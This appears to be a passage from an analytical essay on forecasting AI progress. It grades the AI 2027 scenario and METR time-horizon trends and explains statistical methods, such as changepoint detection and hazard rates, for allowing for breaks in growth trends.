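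The overall figure also depends on how the graders averaged the scores. Seven of the 15 predictions were about compute, so they first averaged within each category. Averaging the individual predictions instead gives 75%. The lowest score was for how much AI speeds up AI research. In a discussion on Second Thoughts, one of the graders said this score was low mostly because the group had revised its estimate of the speed-up at the start of the scenario. The score therefore reflects both slow progress and an error in the starting estimate.

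In August 2026 the AI Futures Project regraded the scenario and estimated that events were moving at 70–90% of the predicted pace, with 75% as its summary figure. This doesn't necessarily mean that events were catching up with the scenario, because the group had dropped older predictions from the evaluation. These included the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, so the SWE-bench miss no longer counted. The group also judged that the scenario's prediction for mid-2026, that China's government would merge the country's AI projects, had largely failed, but no measured trend had supported that prediction.

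### Medians that moved both ways

The same forecasters have changed their dates repeatedly. Daniel Kokotajlo's median had already slipped from 2027 to 2028 when the scenario appeared, according to the subtitle of Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. By the end of 2025, he expected AI systems that could replace all of a company's programmers to arrive in late 2029, and Eli Lifland expected them in mid-2032, according to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) and *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The update moved Kokotajlo's median earlier, to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. This was partly because the group had cut its estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5.

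The largest change came in November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they expected AI systems to make human AI researchers unnecessary in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development. In August, even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the earliest, had given only a 50% chance of this happening before 2029.

Good forecasters should revise in both directions, because a forecaster who always revises the same way could have done so sooner. Shifts of two or three years also fall well within Lifland's range, which spanned decades. But anyone who planned around one of the medians would have had to change the plan several times within two years.

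A more precisely measured forecasting error prompted the November change. METR had attributed perhaps 80% of Anthropic's roughly twofold acceleration to AI, which Lifland and colleagues take to mean that AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, they had put the chance of that outcome at under 4%, even in their most aggressive calculation. The blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had also been cautious, expecting a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

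However, this outcome is itself an estimate. The low end of METR's range for the total acceleration is a factor of 1.3, and if AI caused 80% of that increase, its contribution would be a factor of only 1.24. Infobae reports that METR is sure faster growth in compute was not the cause, but Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. If they are right, the August forecast may have been close.

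### Right about the test, wrong about the work?

Naam thinks these gradings miss a bigger failure. OpenAI and Google have published how often their AI systems succeed at real tasks inside the companies. He calculates that the systems reach 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Converting capability scores into METR's time horizons gives estimates 33 and 41 times as long, and he calculates that the original *AI 2027* curve was more than 100 times too high. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the forecasts implied.

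Some of the gap was expected. METR had warned that specialists might finish its tasks up to ten times faster than the people it timed, which would leave a factor of about three or four unexplained. Employees may also give AI systems harder tasks as the systems improve, which would make the measured success rate rise more slowly than ability. Naam adjusted OpenAI's figures for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, but such adjustments can't fully remove this effect.

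His comparison is evidence against using METR's exponential trend to forecast when AI systems will do a researcher's job, but not against the trend itself on METR's own tasks.

### Is extrapolation better than judgement?

The AI Futures Project's best guess is that quantitative trend extrapolation has a better record than intuition alone. A fair test would compare forecasts made with each method at the same time and about the same question. The closest example is SWE-bench Verified. Pimpale and colleagues extrapolated a score of 87% for the end of 2025, and the median survey respondent predicted 88%. Both forecasts were too high by almost the same amount. Epoch AI found that all the systems it had tested had together solved only 87% of the problems, so either forecast required a single system to solve about as many problems as all of those systems combined.

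On time horizons, extrapolation has done better than the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, mainly because the panel's median forecast implied almost no growth after May. But this is only one question, and extending the seven-month trend from early 2025 also produced a forecast that was far too low. Extrapolation's advantage seems to come more from expecting growth to continue than from estimating its rate precisely.

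These forecasts provide fewer independent tests than their number suggests, because their results all depended on how much AI systems would gain from being trained to reason. METR's trend, the curve of Pimpale and colleagues, the survey and *AI 2027* all date from the few months up to April 2025, and people had scored most of their predictions by early 2026. If the gains from that training had stalled, METR's forecast might have looked accurate and the survey far too optimistic.

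People are also more likely to revisit famous forecasts. They went back to Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like*, which he says he based almost entirely on intuition, because so much of it came true. Astral Codex Ten praises it highly and lists a few misses, such as predicting that AI would beat humans at the game Diplomacy in 2025, which happened in 2022. Nobody has graded the forgotten scenarios from the same year, so we can't tell from the essay's success how well intuition usually works.

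Long-range forecasts have mostly failed or not come due. The roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that AI would match humans by 2010, and later changed the date to 2040. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report had a median forecast of 2050. It extrapolated spending and the price of computing fairly well, but assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year. The actual figure was 200%, according to a passage by Scott Alexander quoted in a comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. Compounded over five years, those rates differ by a factor of 65. Cotra had taken her figure mainly from one study of an old image-recognition task, on which the easy gains had already been made.

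*Situational awareness a two year scorecard* reports that median expert forecasts for human-level AI moved from about 2060 to about 2033 in six years. Either the earlier dates were much too late or the current ones are too early, and it is too soon to know which.

Forecasters looking up to about a year ahead can expect errors of 5 to 20 points on most benchmarks and one or two doublings in the time horizon, whichever method they use. Beyond two years, almost all the scored forecasts of AI capabilities come from judgement, and the best-known ones were too low. METR's seven-month doubling trend implied a one-month horizon in May 2029, which now looks late. Ho and colleagues extended their capability trend to October 2028 and converted the result into a horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. This will be one of the first three-year extrapolations of general AI capability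 that anyone can score, if tasks that long can still be measured.

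## How can a forecast allow for a change of regime?

METR's seven-month doubling trend turned out too low because growth sped up, and the interval around its slope didn't allow for such a change. A forecaster can allow for one by estimating how likely a break is each year and how fast growth might be afterwards, then projecting growth under each possibility.

### A three-year example

Suppose the time horizon of the best AI systems doubles three times a year. At the start of each year, there is a 20% chance that growth switches permanently to a new rate, which is equally likely to be one doubling a year or six.

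| When growth switches | Probability | Total doublings if it slows | Total doublings if it speeds up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of year 1 | 20% | 3 | 18 |
| Start of year 2 | 16% | 5 | 15 |
| Start of year 3 | 13% | 7 | 12 |
| Never | 51% | 9 | 9 |

The chance of no switch is 0.8³, or 51%, in which case the horizon doubles nine times. The other outcomes range from 3 to 18 doublings, or growth by a factor of 8 to about 260,000. Starting from Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours, the slowest case gives a horizon of 96 hours, no switch gives about three working years, and the fastest case gives about 1,600 working years.

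The median is still nine doublings, the same as for a plain exponential. The mean would be misleading because the horizon's mean growth is 29,000-fold, 57 times the median, and almost nine-tenths of that mean comes from the single path on which growth speeds up immediately. The probability of reaching a threshold is more useful. The horizon is certain to reach one working year (2,000 hours) within three years under the plain exponential, but the chance falls to 76% with a possible switch.

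These results depend heavily on the hazard rate, the chance of a switch each year:

| Hazard rate | No switch in 3 years | Working-year horizon within 3 years | Standard deviation after 3 years, in doublings | No switch in 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 86% | 93% | 2.1 | 60% |
| 10% | 73% | 86% | 2.9 | 35% |
| 20% | 51% | 76% | 4.1 | 11% |
| 40% | 22% | 61% | 5.5 | 0.6% |

Statisticians have several methods for estimating such numbers from data, and they need different amounts of history.

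### Regimes that come back

Hamilton (1989), in *A New Approach to the Economic Analysis of Nonstationary Time Series*, modelled US economic growth after the Second World War as switching between a regime of positive growth and one of negative growth. Since nobody observes the regime directly, his algorithm uses output figures to estimate how likely each regime was at each date, along with the growth rates and the chances of switching. He found that the switches recur and could serve as an objective definition of a recession. After a typical recession, growth resumed but output stayed permanently 3% lower than it would otherwise have been.

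Hamilton could estimate how often the economy changes regime because the postwar period contains several recessions, but no regime in AI progress is known to have recurred. Recurrence also matters for long forecasts, because errors from alternating fast and slow spells partly cancel over a decade, while the error from missing a lasting switch grows every year.

### Detecting a break that has happened

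*Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) drops the assumption that regimes return. Its method keeps a probability for every possible "run length", meaning the time since the last break. For each run length, it makes a separate forecast using only the data since that break. When a new measurement arrives, the method raises the probability of the run lengths whose forecasts fit it well. At each step, a run ends with probability H, the hazard rate, and otherwise grows by one. The overall forecast is the average across run lengths, weighted by their probabilities. It becomes less certain just after a break because there is little data from the new regime yet.

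In the three-year example, suppose the measured horizon doubles five times in the first year. The trend implied three doublings, and a switch would have brought one or six. The measured gain is the difference between two measurements, each typically off by half a doubling. The probability that growth has switched to six doublings a year is then 72% with a hazard rate of 20%, but only 35% with a hazard rate of 5%.

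So the forecaster needs a hazard rate even to detect a break. More data would soon show whether this break happened, but would help little in predicting the next one, because a constant hazard rate doesn't depend on when the last break came. Adams and MacKay set the rate in advance in all three of their demonstrations. They assumed one break per 250 measurements for rock layers along a well and for daily stock returns, and one per 1,000 weeks for deadly explosions in coal mines.

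### Learning from past breaks

In *Forecasting Time Series Subject to Multiple Structural Breaks*, Pesaran, Pettenuzzo and Timmermann (2004) estimated how often new breaks occur and how large they are. They assumed that each regime's parameters are drawn from a common distribution, and that its probability of continuing from one month to the next is drawn from another. The next regime will therefore probably resemble past ones if those were similar to each other, but the forecast after a break has to be wide if they differed widely.

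They applied this to the interest rate on three-month US Treasury bills. In monthly data from 1947 to 1997, they found six breaks separating seven regimes. They then forecast each of the next 60 months. For each month, they calculated the chance that the last regime would still hold and gave its parameters that much weight in the forecast. They gave the remaining weight to new parameters drawn from the common distribution. The weight on the last regime fell steadily as the forecasts reached further ahead.

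Interest rates dropped sharply after 2000. The method that allowed for future breaks had a typical error of 1.36 percentage points, compared with 2.00 to 2.06 for three standard methods that ignored them. In 2001 and 2002, the actual rate was in the outer tenth of the no-break forecast distribution two-thirds of the time, but never in the outer tenth of the distribution that allowed for breaks.

All 60 forecasts started from December 1997, and the same drop in interest rates affected many of them, so their success is closer to one result than to sixty independent ones. The method also pulls its forecast of growth after a break towards the average of earlier regimes. That suits interest rates, which had moved within a limited range for fifty years, but AI may have no such range. A broader study, *A Comparison of Forecasting Procedures For Macroeconomic Series*, found that breaks mattered for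 forecasting in the vast majority of series, but no single method for handling them stood out.

Even six breaks left the hazard rate, the chance that a regime ends in a given month, uncertain. Six breaks in about 600 months is a rate of 1% a month, but at the average values of the parameters Pesaran and colleagues estimated, the hazard rate for a new regime was 2.8%, with a standard deviation of about 3%.

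### What one or two breaks can show

METR's series covers about seven years. It has one fairly well-supported break, in early 2024, and perhaps a second if the later acceleration at Anthropic counts. Suppose the forecaster's prior is worth α breaks in α + β earlier years. After k breaks in n more years, the estimated hazard rate is

(α + k)/(α + β + n)

| Prior is worth | Hazard rate after one break in 7 years | No break in the next 3 years | Hazard rate after two breaks in 7 years | No break in the next 3 years |
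|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 break in 20 years | 7% | 80% | 11% | 71% |
| 1 break in 2 years (all hazard rates equally likely) | 22% | 51% | 33% | 34% |
| 4 breaks in 10 years | 29% | 38% | 35% | 30% |

After one break, the estimates from the first and third priors still differ by a factor of four, which is more than either estimate changes when a second break is counted.

The size of the next break is even harder to estimate. If growth rates in different regimes follow a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval for their standard deviation runs from 0.6 to 2.2 times the estimated value when there are data from seven regimes, and from 0.4 to 32 times when there are data from only two. The example's rates of one or six doublings a year are therefore guesses, and no method could estimate them from METR's data alone.

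### Where could a hazard rate come from?

Forecasters can estimate the yearly chance of a regime change from how often past technology trends broke. Processor clock speeds grew steadily for 15 years before the trend broke, which suggests a chance of about 7% a year. The cost of DNA sequencing changed pace twice in about 11 years, which suggests about 18% a year. But people remember both cases because the trends broke. A fair estimate would need a sample of trends chosen without knowing how they ended, with a date for every break.

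**The age of the trend.** The duration rule gives a trend that began in 2019 a 70% chance of lasting three more years from May 2026, which is equivalent to a constant hazard rate of 11% a year. A trend that began with o1-preview has a 36% chance, equivalent to 29% a year. The 20% rate in the example lies between the two. A forecaster who uses the rule shouldn't then update on the years the trend has already lasted, because the rule already counts them.

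**Limits on inputs** can indicate when a break is likely, which the other two can't. A forecaster who expects OpenAI's projected slowdown in compute might set the hazard rate at 10% in each of the first two years and 40% in the third. The chance of no switch is then 49%, almost the same as in the example, but the standard deviation falls from 4.1 doublings to 3.2 because a late switch has less time to affect the outcome. A shortage of compute also makes a slowdown more likely than a speed-up, so the two should no longer get equal weight. Pesaran and colleagues suggest a formal version of this approach, in which the chance of a break depends on outside variables such as the risk of an oil shock.

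### Language models as forecasters

*Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, tested how well language models forecast series whose trend might break. It used 29 models with ECI scores from 114 to 155. In the main test, the models saw the first 60 days of each of 50 simulated epidemics as unlabelled numbers. Cases grew roughly exponentially until a public health measure slowed transmission. The models forecast five percentiles, from the 10th to the 90th, for dates up to 210 days ahead.

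More capable systems made worse forecasts. The rank correlation between ECI score and accuracy was −0.62, with a 95% interval of −0.83 to −0.26. On series that grew in a straight line before a sudden drop, the correlation was +0.61, though one appendix describes the straight-line result as showing no relationship. Merrill and colleagues conclude that the negative correlation comes from combining superlinear growth, meaning growth faster than a straight line, with a risk of regime change.

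They found the same pattern in COVID-19 cases, house prices before the 2008 crash and episodes of hyperinflation, but they chose these examples because a break had occurred. The measles data are a better test because they cover every suitable season in US states from 1928 to 1962, 1,339 in all. More capable systems forecast measles better two weeks ahead (+0.64) but worse 20 weeks ahead (−0.41).

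The more capable systems gave wider ranges, raising the 90th percentile to follow the growth while the 10th percentile barely changed. On measles, the systems' ranges were generally too low. Outcomes 16 weeks ahead fell below the forecast 90th percentile only 21% of the time, when they should have done so 90% of the time. More capable systems came closer to 90%, but they scored worse overall because they overshot by enormous amounts in ordinary seasons.

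That score, the continuous ranked probability score, measures errors in the units of the series. For a forecast that names a single value, it equals the absolute error. If the time horizon grows 512-fold, a forecast of 262,144-fold growth has an error of 261,632, while a forecast of 8-fold growth has an error of only 504. Measured in doublings, the errors are nine and six. When Merrill and colleagues scored forecasts from a strategy game only on the probability of exceeding one threshold, the more capable systems scored better. The ranking therefore depends on whether huge overestimates matter more than underestimates that are proportionally as large.

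Merrill and colleagues also didn't test superlinear growth that continues, where following the trend would presumably have given accurate forecasts. Epidemics always turn down eventually, so bold extrapolation tends to fail on them. Whether it is a mistake in general depends on the hazard rate, which is how often superlinear trends break. The newest systems tested also score about ten ECI points below the best current ones.

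The study gives better evidence about a different mistake, which is knowing that a trend may end but forecasting as if it will continue. Telling the systems that the trend "may or may not continue" didn't improve their forecasts for COVID-19 or hyperinflation. Naming the disease and country fixed the COVID-19 forecasts, but naming the country and period didn't help with hyperinflation, even though the systems that Merrill and colleagues questioned recognised the crisis in 46 of 48 cases. Claude Opus 4.6 noted that a currency reform could stabilise Brazil's prices but still followed the trend, and its median forecasts were about seven million times too high. Human forecasters can make the same mistake if they add a warning about regime change to a forecast but leave its numbers unchanged.

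### When every growth model is wrong

A forecast with breaks still assumes that the forecaster has described the possible breaks correctly. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg dealt with this kind of error in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), which discusses the safety case for the Large Hadron Collider. If an argument puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, but one argument in a thousand has a serious flaw, most of the risk may lie in the flaw. They write the probability of an event X as

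P(X) = P(X | A)P(A) + P(X | not A)P(not A)

where A means that the argument is sound.

In the three-year example, the model rules out a near-halt, in which the horizon doubles fewer than three times. If there is a 10% chance that the whole set-up is wrong, and a 20% chance of a near-halt in that case, the probability of a near-halt rises from zero to 2%. The chance of a working-year horizon changes much less proportionally. If it is 50% when the set-up is wrong, the total falls from 76% to 73%. The possibility that the set-up is wrong therefore matters most for outcomes that the growth models treat as almost impossible.

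The forecaster can base P(not A) on how often outcomes fell outside the ranges given in past forecasts, though AI forecasts offer few independent cases. P(X | not A) is harder to estimate, because by definition no growth model on the list can supply it. A rough guess is still better than the zero the forecaster would otherwise use.

### Watching for precursors

Didier Sornette, a physicist at ETH Zürich who studies financial crashes, thinks the largest events in many systems, which he calls "dragon-kings", come from mechanisms that don't operate in ordinary times. In *Not Sigmoids, Not Exponentials*, Runchey applies this idea to AI, arguing that a curve fitted to earlier progress can't predict a transition caused by a new mechanism. Runchey says forecasters should instead look for measurable signs that the conditions for a transition are developing, as Sornette's group does by monitoring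 about 25,000 financial assets a day.

But the tool that Runchey takes from Sornette is itself a curve:

log h = A + (T − t)^m × [B + D cos(ω log(T − t) − φ)]

Here h is the time horizon and T is the date of the transition. If m lies between 0 and 1, growth accelerates towards T. The cosine adds pauses and spurts that come closer and closer together. In financial crashes ω is usually about 6 to 8, which makes each cycle 2.2 to 2.8 times shorter than the one before. If one cycle took a year, the next would take about five months and the one after that about two. METR measures too few AI systems to reveal a pattern like that. Runchey acknowledges that its data are too short to estimate seven parameters, and he does not fit the formula to them or predict a date.

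He prefers this curve because it can be shown wrong in several ways before T, whereas he thinks METR's exponential can't be. That is unfair, because the exponential gives dated forecasts that people can score, and METR's seven-month version has already missed. He also reads T as the date when the horizon stops being finite, but in the formula with m between 0 and 1, the horizon is still finite at T and only its growth rate becomes infinite.

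The advice to watch for precursors doesn't depend on this curve. Sarma and colleagues recommend tracking several indicators in real time and agreeing in advance which results would force a reassessment. Their examples are AI systems that complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own, and AI systems that automate more than half of AI research. Forecasters can use such signs to update the hazard rate. If a sign is twice as likely to appear when a break is coming as when one isn't, seeing it raises a 20% hazard rate to 33%. Forecasters would have to estimate that ratio by judgement, because one or two past breaks are too few to show how reliable any sign is.

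### Scenarios without probabilities

Some planners describe possible futures without assigning probabilities to them. For example, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by an international group of experts, describes futures up to 2030 in which progress slows, continues at its present pace or accelerates.

Sarma and colleagues argue for using forecasts this way. Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is, because it is plausible and would have grave consequences. Precise probabilities would also imply knowledge that nobody has, since forecasters have no track record on artificial general intelligence. Officials can't tell from a bare probability whether their actions would change it, so Sarma and colleagues want forecasts that compare outcomes under different policies. They add that plans for demanding scenarios often work in easier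 ones.

One objection to offering scenarios without probabilities is that any budget weights them anyway, because money spent preparing for one can't be spent on another. Calling a scenario "plausible" also implies that it is likely enough to be worth the effort. Some decision rules use no probabilities, but they can lead to strange choices. Under one such rule, minimax regret, a planner chooses the action whose worst possible regret is smallest. Suppose a precaution costs $1 billion and would prevent a loss of $10 billion if growth speeds up within three years. Preparing needlessly wastes $1 billion, while failing to prepare can leave the planner $9 billion worse off, so a planner following the rule would prepare even if the chance of a speed-up were one in a million.

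For a planner who assigns probabilities, the precaution is worth taking if that chance is above 10%. In the three-year example, the chance is 7% at a hazard rate of 5% a year, 14% at 10% and 24% at 20%, and the break-even rate is about 7%. A planner who is sure only that the rate is between 10% and 40% can take the precaution without a more precise estimate. If the rate could be anywhere from 5% to 20%, the planner has to decide how much weight to give the low values, and scenarios without probabilities don't help with that.
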